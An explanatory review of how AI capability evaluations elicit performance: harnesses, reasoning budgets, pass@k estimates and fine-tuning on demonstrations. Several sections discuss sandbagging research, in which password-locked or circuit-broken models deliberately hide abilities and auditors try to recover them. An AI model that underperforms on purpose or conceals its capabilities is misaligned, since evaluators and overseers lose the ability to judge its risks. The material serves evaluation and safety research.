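Schema required substantial engineering, but Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, made a much smaller change to an agent built on Codex. He compared two versions that differed in one instruction, which encouraged the model to stop and report when it was struggling or unsure. A simple script then resumed the same conversation with a reminder of the goal but no advice about the task.

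The instruction raised ARC-AGI-3 scores by 1.37 to 7.29 points across four combinations of model and effort level. It also helped in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze, a benchmark of labyrinths, but made little consistent difference on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The models used more tokens to achieve the gains on the games. Rodionov's experiments can't establish whether stopping helped the model use what it knew or just made it reason more.

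Rodionov's second change is more telling because it gave the agent no new information. The description of ARC-AGI-3 already included a rule for when to reset a game. Rodionov told the model not to reset games and had the script do it whenever a game ended in failure. Moving this rule from the description to the script closed roughly 34% to 60% of the gap between the general agent and one designed for ARC-AGI-3. The model apparently hadn't followed the rule reliably when it was only in the description.

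More guidance can also hurt performance. In another test, the agent played seven tutorial labyrinths before the scored one. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's scores with both versions of the instruction and at both effort levels. GPT-5.6 Sol benefited from them at extra-high effort, but at the maximum setting the effects were small and mixed. Evaluators who add examples to a prompt therefore need to run the task without them too, and to repeat the comparison for each new model.

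### Elicitation or added capability

Whether the Provider Adapter brought out an ability Astra already had or gave it a new one depends partly on what the test is for. The weights were the same and the better scores cost less, so the 37-point difference fits the definition of an elicitation gap. The adapter also meets Greenblatt and colleagues' standard for a reasonable prompt, since it contains nothing about the games. It preserves only the record of play and what the model produced.

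François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, made a similar distinction when he responded to OpenAI's results for Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings open to every customer, provided testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize nevertheless keeps the Standard harness, because it treats deciding what to remember as part of the ability being tested. It believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games using only its own notes, and 62.7% is the right figure for judging that ability. The shared interface also allows comparisons between models, which can go wrong when people mix scores from different harnesses. TNW admits that its launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% without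 saying that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness.

However, a shared interface isn't perfectly neutral. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that removes it may handicap them more than it does models trained differently. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol is higher than Claude Opus 5's 30.16%, but that comparison is also flawed because Sol's score is for the public games and Opus 5's is for the Semi-Private ones.

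At the other extreme, some harnesses add capability. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness hand-built for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. The engineers had supplied a strategy for the first game but nothing comparable for the second.

Code tools and Schema are harder to classify. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a maze solver, then added modules to handle combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize counts these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people it tested had no code interpreter. That is sensible when comparing the model with people, but the distinction matters less to an evaluator who wants to know what a later user could do with the model, since that user will probably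 have a code interpreter.

People designed Schema's method of inquiry, which is a real contribution, but the model writes the program for each game. The fairest test is whether a harness works on tasks its designers hadn't seen. Schema did well on three benchmarks with different kinds of game, so it looks more like elicitation than the Duke harness does. However, its ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench results are for public games.

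### When the model is hiding the ability

These harnesses are all built on the assumption that the model is trying. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when it isn't. They trained password-locked models, as Greenblatt and colleagues had, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. They also made a more resistant kind using circuit-breaking, a training method that here disrupts the model's internal representations when the password is missing.

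The researchers used two tasks. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, and APPS is a set of problems that the model has to solve by writing a working program. They compared fine-tuning with putting examples in the prompt, prefilling (writing the first words of the model's reply), and activation steering (adding a chosen signal to the model's internal state).

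On the multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, although this was somewhat harder with the circuit-broken ones. Combinations of techniques worked better than single ones, and steering was ineffective. On the programming problems, no prompt worked on the circuit-broken models. Only further training recovered the ability, either on good demonstrations or on examples that taught the model to stop refusing.

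Two tasks are too few to show that prompts can recover knowledge but not reasoning, because these two differ in several ways at once. The multiple-choice task mainly tests recall and needs only a single letter, which a guess gets right a quarter of the time, while the coding task tests problem-solving and needs a long and exact piece of text. A prompt that only partly restores a disrupted model might let it pick the right letter but not write fifty correct lines of code, so the length of the answer alone could explain the result. A better test would include problems that need many steps but have short answers, as well as tasks that need long answers but little reasoning.

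The results also depend on how thoroughly the researchers hid the ability. Another team reported that neither examples nor a basic jailbreak (a prompt meant to bypass a model's restrictions) improved the performance of its own password-locked mathematics model. The team suggested longer training as one explanation, but couldn't rule out that mathematics is easier to hide.

### What academic papers disclose

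Readers of a published evaluation often can't tell which of these choices the evaluator made. In an audit that first appeared in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 academic papers published since 2022 that test language models. They could get machine-readable full text for about a quarter.

Papers disclosed prompting strategy more often than any other setting, in 71.9% of full texts. They disclosed tool use least often, in only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools, well below even the rate for reasoning mode. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.18%) disclosed every setting that applied, and none of the 705 papers on education did. The overall share has risen from 0.6% for papers published in 2023 to 3% for those from 2026.

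Some papers don't even specify which model version they tested. The audit classed 995 papers from 2025 and 2026 as testing nothing newer than GPT-3.5, but only 207 of them named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others gave only the name "ChatGPT", so the audit classed them using an assumed version.

Many papers also tested a weaker tier of model when a stronger one from the same family was available. Gringras and Salahshoor compared 4,014 such pairs on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found a median difference of 12.63 points, about one major model generation. That figure depends heavily on 2,588 pairs of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which qualified only because the audit's dates put the two releases exactly 90 days apart, the maximum allowed. Using OpenAI's own date for GPT-4, a day earlier, excludes those pairs and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

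A team may have used a good harness without describing it, so missing information doesn't prove poor elicitation. The audit relied on a language model to extract the settings, and the papers with accessible full text were disproportionately about medicine and education. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the evaluations, so they don't know how many of the conclusions would change with better settings.

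## Reasoning budgets and repeated attempts

Even in a good harness, a model can run out of tokens, time or money before it finishes a task. Its reasoning budget is the amount of these it may use on one attempt. An evaluator with more resources can raise that budget, or keep it fixed and run the model again from the start. Both usually improve the score, but for different reasons, and one may help a lot on a task where the other barely helps.

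### Longer attempts

A model with a larger budget can keep building on what it has written. It can check a result, drop an approach that isn't working and try another. If it has tools, it can run its code and read the error message. All of this depends on some sign that the current answer is wrong.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, tested how much such signs matter. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and allowed up to 999 submissions. In one condition the model learned after each submission whether it was right, and in the other it learned only that its answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 points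 with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software repair, the gains were closer, at 16.0 and 12.7 points, perhaps because a model that can run code already gets feedback from it.

Many attempts stall well before the tokens run out, so a larger budget alone would not help them. The harness stopped an attempt after three consecutive submissions with the same meaning. In runs without feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of attempts on SWE-Bench Pro, on the medical benchmark HealthBench and on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

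Models also abandon correct answers. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions was right. When they counted only the first or last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. If any correct submission counts as a success, the solve rate can't fall as the budget grows, so it can't show whether extra reasoning did harm.

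### More attempts

A fresh attempt doesn't build on the mistakes of the previous one. Models sample tokens partly at random, so a second attempt may also reason differently. But someone then has to choose among the answers.

The simplest method is a majority vote, which works when the right answer is the most common one, even if most attempts are wrong. If a model is right 30% of the time and its errors are spread over dozens of different answers, a vote over many attempts will nearly always be right. But if it gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time, adding more attempts makes the vote more likely to pick that answer. Voting also needs answers that match exactly, so it suits numerical answers better than long programs, which rarely match.

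Automatic checks, such as unit tests for code and proof checkers for formal mathematics, can find successes that are too rare to win a vote. Without an automatic check, evaluators sometimes use another model as a judge, and the judge has to be very accurate when successes are rare. If 1% of attempts are right, and the judge accepts every right answer but also 2% of the wrong ones, only about a third of the answers it accepts will be right, however many attempts are made.

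A 2024 study by Brown and colleagues, quoted in METR's (2026) review of ways to measure agents' ability, found that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept growing as the number of attempts increased over four orders of magnitude. But choosing an answer by voting or with reward models (models trained to score answers) stopped improving results after several hundred attempts.

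Picking the best result afterwards can badly inflate a score. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it also calculated the time horizon of an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on each task. The imaginary agent's 50% horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR doubted that anyone could build an agent that came close to that level with only one attempt per task.

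### Estimating the chance of at least one success

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Evaluators normally estimate it from a larger number of runs, n. If c of them succeeded, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The bottom of the fraction counts every possible group of k runs, and the top counts the groups that contain only failures.

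With 3 successes in 10 runs and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five, and 21 contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. This standard formula is correct on average, whereas putting the observed rate of 30% straight into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 83.2% here and is too low on average. The standard formula only works for k up to n, so estimating the result of a hundred attempts from ten runs requires further assumptions.

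For a whole benchmark, the evaluator should estimate pass@k separately for each task and then take the mean, because tasks differ so much. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, an older model, on 48 problems. Each run solved six. If every problem had had the same one-in-eight chance, the two runs together should have solved about 11. They solved eight, since some problems were within the model's reach both times and most were out of reach both times. (One run used the web app and the other Epoch's own harness, so they weren't exact repeats.)

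### What zero successes can rule out

If a model fails a task in all 50 runs, the formula gives zero for every k up to 50, although the model might still succeed occasionally. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is the rate p at which 50 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 5.8%.

If the true rate were that high, 100 independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. A user who tried 100 times would therefore succeed at least once about 99.7% of the time. The same calculation for other numbers of runs:

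| Failures in a row | Upper bound on success rate per run | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 99.7% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 45% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

The bound is the highest success rate compatible with the result, and the true rate may well be zero. An evaluator can't tell from fifty failures whether the task is beyond the model or whether a persistent user would almost certainly get it done.

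The calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of success and that the user works under the same conditions as the evaluator. A user with a better harness could succeed more often than the bound allows. The calculation also assumes that all 50 runs were on one task. If the 50 failures came from five runs on each of ten tasks, the bound for any single task would be 45%. GPT-5 solved some tasks in every run and others in none, which is a reason not to pool tasks as if they were equally hard.

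Above all, the user has to be able to recognise a success. Someone with 100 answers has gained little if about six are right and they can't tell which. Trying each answer is sometimes a good enough check. For example, a software exploit either gets into the system or doesn't. But a failed exploit may alert the defenders, so an attacker may not get 100 tries.

### Do the curves flatten?

A budget curve plots the success rate against the tokens a model may use. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that published evaluations typically allow with their own much larger ones. Their increases ranged from less than double to more than 600-fold, so the last column here divides each gain by the number of tenfold steps in the increase:

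| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Mean gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

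Terminal-Bench scores rose only slightly, but the budget also grew little, and all six models were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the typical budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

Larger budgets help most clearly on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular in March 2026, reports that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In the later data from McFadyen and colleagues, all ten models tested on AISI's suite of short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens.

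On METR's software tasks, by contrast, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was given 32 million tokens per attempt but made only modest gains beyond 5 million. Ord reads METR's earlier chart for GPT-5 as showing the same pattern, where every agent's time horizon levels off as spending rises while the human line keeps climbing. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, goes further and argues that agents mostly either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all.

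Part of the disagreement is about what counts as flattening. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* argues that extra tokens bring diminishing returns and that performance eventually plateaus. AISI's cyber curves also show diminishing returns, because each equal gain takes twice as many tokens as the one before, but that isn't a plateau. The difference matters a lot to a user who has the budget for several more doublings.

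The budget at which a model stops improving also varies with the model's age. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the AISI study levelled off earliest, and later ones generally kept improving to larger budgets. METR's finding about 5 million tokens concerns a model from November 2025, so it's a poor guide to how much a 2026 model can use. A model can level off because it can't get any further or because little of the task remains. On *The Last Ones*, AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low score, whereas Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps.

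### What early stopping hides

A token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task rise with the time the task takes a skilled person, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. The task *The Last Ones* takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

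Time horizons therefore depend heavily on the token budget. For the leading models on AISI's hacking challenges, the 80% horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A laboratory that tests each new model at the same low limit could underestimate both the models' abilities and how fast they are improving.

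### One long attempt or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also asked how best to use a fixed number of tokens. They compared one attempt that used the whole budget with ten attempts that used a tenth each, counting the ten as a success if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, it added less than three points, and only when the total budget was close to the maximum. With smaller budgets, each short attempt ran out of tokens before making any real progress.

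Newer models gained less from splitting their reasoning budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. This comparison is also biased towards short attempts, since a real user would have to work out which of the ten answers was right.

An evaluator who makes many short attempts may therefore miss what one long attempt would find. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, an average run cost about $10, so a hundred long attempts at one task would cost roughly $1,000. Doing that for every task in a large suite is much harder to afford.

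### FrontierMath Erdős

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests both reasoning budgets and repeated attempts on 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, so success is easy to recognise however many attempts fail.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives results for five models with one attempt per problem, which ended at $300 or 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varied agent set-ups. Across all attempts, which cost over $220,000, Astra solved five problems:

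| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, so repeating them did not raise the number of problems solved. Every solution to the other three cost more than $300. A hundred attempts at the official limit might have solved none of these three, but costs vary widely between attempts (nearly sixfold on problem 74), so a cheaper success is possible.

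A pricing error makes the returns clearer. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the benchmark, so the harness used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 cost $545 to $572. Astra solved problem 1 during this run for $405, and Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it from the official score. The run solved three problems and must have cost about $37,000 at the true prices. Further attempts cost more than $180,000 and solved two more. Some of that money went on problems Astra had already solved, so spending it differently might have led to more solutions.

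The failures are harder to interpret. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures, between two and five at each, and solved none. Three failures on a problem are only weak evidence that Astra can't solve it. If Astra had a one-in-three chance per attempt, as its record on problems 548 and 571 might suggest, it would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. If several of the 56 problems were like this, Astra would probably have solved at least one, but if only one or two were, it could easily have solved none.

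Requiring proofs in Lean also makes the test harder than the mathematics alone would. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, on distances between points in the plane, its written proof was 18 pages long. The later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mostly because it had to derive a known result that Lean's library lacked. A model could find a correct argument and still use up $300 trying to formalise it.

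By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. TNW reported that an unreleased model had written those proofs, so they don't show what Astra could have done with a larger budget.

### Choosing a budget

The right budget depends on which users the evaluator is worried about. McFadyen and colleagues note that the expensive end of a curve indicates what a well-resourced actor could achieve, and the cheap end indicates what almost anyone could. A criminal who can attack thousands of targets will care about the average cost of a success, while a government that wants to break into one particular network will care whether the model can do it at all.

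Irregular's measure, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, suits the criminal's case. This cost per success is high at very low budgets because hardly any attempts succeed, and it rises again at very high budgets because hopeless attempts run longer. The most economical budget per attempt is the one between these extremes where the cost per success is lowest. Testing for the government's case should not stop at that budget, because the hardest successes may require a much larger one.

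The price of human labour can help set an upper limit on reasoning budgets. METR (2026) proposes measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than the agent. A buyer who can hire experts has little reason to spend more than that on the model. But someone planning a biological attack may be unable to hire experts, and might be willing to pay more than a legitimate employer would. Current budgets are often far below the price of human labour. Redwood Research found that agents' successful runs on tasks around their own time horizon cost much less than human labour, with no upward trend across models.

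Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* sets budgets large enough for long tasks. Agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code, and the current leaderboard allows up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit almost perfectly in 14 hours for $251, though it may have seen the original code in training. Epoch thinks the same job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Many software benchmarks stop at $1 to $10 per task, which would have given Opus 4.7 no real chance of rebuilding the toolkit. Token prices also fall, so a hobbyist may be able to afford a budget that only a large company could afford at release, while the model is still in use.

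### When to extend a curve

Some relevant budgets are too expensive to test, so evaluators have to estimate performance at those budgets from cheaper runs. This is most defensible when performance has risen steadily over several doublings of the budget and the extrapolation is short. Evaluators can check the method directly by holding out the most expensive runs and predicting their results from the rest. If a curve fitted up to 10 million tokens correctly predicts the result at 50 million, a forecast for 250 million has some support, but a forecast for 50 billion has very little.

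Even if a model's success rate has risen steadily with each doubling of its token budget, the trend must eventually flatten because the rate can't exceed 100%. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so one more doubling would suggest roughly 35%. At that pace, the model would reach about 100% thirteen doublings after 50 million tokens, and a fourteenth would take it past 100%.

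Looking only at the early part of a long run isn't quite the same as running the model on a small budget because, as METR points out, an agent that knows its limit may plan differently. In the Erdős run, Astra could check its remaining budget, but when it had actually spent $300, the tool showed about $140 left. It might have submitted something sooner had it known. In METR's tests, some models scored higher near the end of the budget because the harness reminded them to submit.

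AISI is working on forecasts from runs with smaller budgets but still lists their reliability as an open question. If a task has no successes at any budget, there is no curve to extrapolate. A flat curve is safer to extrapolate than a rising one, but only for the same model and harness, as Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores under two harnesses illustrate.

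## Fine-tuning on worked demonstrations

Better prompts, harnesses and budgets don't change the model's weights. An evaluator with training access can also fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the task and test it again. But a higher score after training is hard to interpret, because the training may have taught the model something new, and nobody normally knows how high the score could have gone.

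### Models with a known hidden ability

Greenblatt and colleagues got round this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They knew of only a few natural cases in which prompting had failed to bring out an ability, too few for a systematic study. So they built their password-locked models by fine-tuning each one to give strong answers when the prompt contained the password and weak answers when it didn't.

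The weak answers came from a much smaller model. The default password, which appeared before and after each problem, was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as "Fluffy rugs are the best", so that the model would respond only to the correct one.

The locked model's score with the password shows how well it can do, and its score without the password shows what an ordinary evaluation would find. If these scores are 50% and 10%, a method that reaches 48% without the password has recovered nearly all the hidden ability, while one that reaches 20% has missed most of it. Krasheninnikov, who co-wrote the work, gives this known target as the main attraction of locked models in the talk *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation* (2024). Researchers still use them for the same purpose. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural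 interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tests its method on two kinds of locked model, and avoids using the password because an evaluator who knew it would not need elicitation.

A lock made by fine-tuning may be too easy to undo with more fine-tuning. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) trained a model until it stopped producing stories with a twist, then easily restored the ability with further training. The information the model needed to recognise such stories had remained in its internal activity throughout. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also trained some very small models that had the lock from the start. These models applied sequences of simple functions to short strings of numbers, and unlocking them took two to four times as many demonstrations. The total was still small, but this was a toy task.

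### One demonstration in 2024

The main experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing programs, solving competition problems from the MATH dataset, explaining the mistake in a piece of faulty code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The demonstrations for the programming and mathematics tasks were solutions by GPT-4, then a leading model.

On the three tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 worked little better than four. Training on one demonstration meant repeating it 256, 512 or 1,024 times, but each run took only about an hour on a single graphics processor.

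MATH is the most relevant task because Greenblatt and colleagues chose it to represent chain-of-thought reasoning. Krasheninnikov reports that eight examples recovered most of the locked performance. Eight solutions can't teach a model algebra, geometry and number theory, so it must already have known how to solve most of the problems. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics, or one level of difficulty, worked about as well as a mixture, so an evaluator who could write solutions only to the easier problems would still have unlocked the harder ones.

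Explaining faulty code was the exception among the long-answer tasks. The model improved quickly but never reached its score with the password, however many reference explanations it trained on. It came very close when the demonstrations came from the strong model it had learned to imitate when given the password. That strong model had developed its skill through reinforcement learning and wrote better explanations than a model that had only imitated the reference ones. Weaker demonstrations can therefore keep fine-tuning from fully recovering an ability the model already has.

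### Why multiple choice took hundreds

MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations. The models had to answer without a chain of thought, so each demonstration was a question and a single letter. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a long answer gives the model more information per example and is harder to memorise. A choice among four letters carries at most two bits of information, whereas training on a worked solution can correct the model at hundreds of tokens. A model can also memorise a few dozen letters without changing how it answers other questions.

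This explanation is plausible, but the amount of information can't be the only factor. Suppose, as a simplification, that the strong source gives the right letter a probability of 60% and the weak source gives it 25%. A correct answer is then 2.4 times as likely to come from the strong source as from the weak one, and ten correct answers are more than 6,000 times as likely. An ideal learner that only had to choose between the two sources would need about ten examples. Fine-tuning needed far more, so it must have used the information inefficiently.

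The MMLU experiment also used a different base model and a learning rate ten times lower, and its strong answers were only the correct letters. A cleaner test would train one copy of a locked mathematics model on full solutions and another on final answers alone.

### Weaker demonstrators

Greenblatt and colleagues repeated the training with demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often gave wrong answers. The locked models then scored higher than Llama 7B but often far below their own scores with the password, and more demonstrations didn't close the gap. They probably outperformed it because its errors were too hard for them to imitate exactly.

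This matters most when evaluators test the best model available. GPT-4 wrote demonstrations for much weaker 7-billion-parameter models, but a developer with a new leading model has no stronger model to write them. For Claude 3, Anthropic used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude to elicit abilities relevant to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Greenblatt and colleagues think their Llama 7B result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such an evaluation.

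### The auditing game

In December 2025, researchers at AISI, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic published results for much larger models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team built five models, and another had to work out which were sandbagging, which means concealing their ability by performing below it. Two of the five, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on Intercode CTF, a set of hacking challenges.

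For each model and task, the testers looked for a question that the model consistently got wrong and Claude Opus 4 consistently got right. They fine-tuned the model on one successful transcript from Opus 4, for up to 64 passes, and tested it at several points along the way. The table gives scores in percent. Its last column shows how the original Llama 3.3, which never had a lock, did after the same kind of training:

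| Model and task | No password | With password | After one demonstration | Original model after one demonstration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 75 | 90 | 92 | 91 |
| Cedar, BigCodeBench (programming) | 44 | 48 | 53 | 50 |
| Cedar, Intercode CTF (hacking) | 31 | 58 | 59 | 63 |
| Cedar, GPQA Diamond (science) | 37 | 45 | 54 | 55 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
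| Oak, Intercode CTF (hacking) | 28 | 41 | 64 | 63 |

One demonstration restored at least the password score in every case. (The testers ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking task during the contest, so its result comes from later analysis.)

Oak gained about 35 points from one demonstration, although the password raised its score by only 13. The original Llama 3.3 scored 56% on the same challenges, so the fine-tuning that installed Oak's lock had probably also done damage that the password didn't undo. The demonstration repaired this damage as well. The original model gained 6 points from the same kind of training, so a few of Oak's points were ordinary improvement.

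The password score was therefore too low a target in this study. The original model after one demonstration is a better comparison, and both locked models finished within four points of it on every task. This is stronger evidence of full recovery than beating the password score, but it doesn't show the best score Llama 3.3 could reach with more demonstrations or another harness.

Models without a lock also improved. Baobab rose from 55% to 65% on GPQA Diamond, and the small Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 points on BIG-Bench Hard. A large gain from one demonstration therefore doesn't prove that a model was hiding a capability. It may just have been answering in a poor format or reasoning too briefly.

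### Choosing when to stop training

The testers reported each model's score from the point in training where it did best on the evaluation itself. This inflates scores, because the best of several noisy results is partly luck. Suppose five versions of a model would each get 50% in the long run, and an evaluator tests each on a different set of 200 questions. The best of the five will score about 54% on average. Testing all five on the same questions reduces the effect, because questions that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the others.

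This much luck can't explain Oak's 35 points, but it could account for part of Baobab's 10. The 2024 study has the same weakness, because Greenblatt and colleagues chose among three training lengths by their scores on the test problems. They did average each score over three runs, which reduces the noise.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing the stopping point on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. In a safety evaluation, a small overestimate is less dangerous than an underestimate. The inflation is more harmful when researchers compare elicitation methods, because a method with more stopping points has more chances to get a high score by luck.

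### Teaching or eliciting

Baobab's score at tic-tac-toe rose from 28% to 98% after training on one demonstration. Unlike the locked models' gains, this improvement probably didn't come from an ability the model already had. The opponent in this test always responds the same way to the same moves, so a model can win or draw every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Training on the demonstration gives the model the solution, much as putting a French-English dictionary in the prompt gives it the ability to translate.

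Cedar's gain at the same game had a different cause. Training on one winning game raised its score from 59% to 100%, but so did training on one science question from GPQA Diamond. The science transcript contained no tic-tac-toe moves, so Cedar must already have been able to play.

A single gain can also come from both teaching and eliciting. Maple, another model without a lock, went from 5% to 59% after training on one game, but putting a winning game in its prompt had already raised it to 48%. Part of that improvement came from seeing how to call the game's tools correctly, since Maple had been making many malformed calls. Fixing those calls let Maple use whatever skill it had, but copying the moves gave it a result it might not have been able to work out itself.

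These results suggest several checks for other tasks. Evaluators can change the test so that copying no longer works, for example by making the opponent vary its replies. They can use demonstrations of an unrelated task to show whether a gain depends on the content of the example, as was done for Cedar. They can also give the same training to a model that almost certainly lacks the ability. On the hacking challenges, one demonstration raised Llama 3.1 8B only from 21% to 25%, so a single transcript probably didn't teach Oak to hack.

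*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) tries to formalize the distinction between teaching and eliciting with definitions, proofs and toy models. The boundary may still be hard to draw in practice. For example, a model that knows every technique in a cyberattack but has never combined them might learn to do so from three examples. Some people would call that teaching, and others would call it eliciting.

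Whether fine-tuning added an ability or the model already had it matters less if a later user can also fine-tune the model, because an ability that three examples can add is then nearly as dangerous as an existing one. The distinction is important if the user can only write prompts, though an example in the prompt may also provide some of what training adds. In either case, the evaluator needs to know whether the gain extends beyond the examples. Baobab's 98%, for example, would be a poor guide to how it would play against other opponents.

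### Demonstrations of a different task

An evaluator may have good demonstrations of ordinary programming but none of the dangerous task. This mattered surprisingly little in the 2024 experiments. When a model was password-locked on both programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on demonstrations of either task largely restored its performance on the other, even if the tasks had different passwords. Transfer between MMLU subjects was less consistent.

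In the auditing game, transfer between tasks depended on how widely the model underperformed. Training Cedar on one GPQA Diamond transcript improved its hacking score by 17 points. Oak underperformed only on hacking, and training it on other tasks barely changed its hacking score. Good performance on one task therefore doesn't guarantee that the model is doing its best on another, even after training.

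Taylor and colleagues also saw no improvement in either locked model after training on about 4,000 examples of not refusing requests, and most scores fell. Hofstätter and colleagues had recovered hidden programming ability with this kind of training. Taylor and colleagues point out that earlier studies often used examples much closer to the evaluation. The evidence favours demonstrations of the exact task, but these are also the hardest to get when the task is dangerous or unusual.

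### Demonstrations for reasoning models

Neither study included a reasoning model. Taylor and colleagues warn that demonstrations from another model could disrupt the distinctive styles of reasoning that such models develop. Several experiments on ordinary training suggest that this is a real problem.

*Learning on the Job* (2025) gives the clearest example. It describes training a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on human-written solutions to the GSM8K test questions. After one pass through the solutions, the model's score on those same questions had fallen. The solutions are very brief, and the model seems to have copied their brevity before it learned anything useful from their content. In the same paper, a model trained on reasoning written by another model, QwQ-32B, began to repeat "actually" over and over when attempting competition problems.

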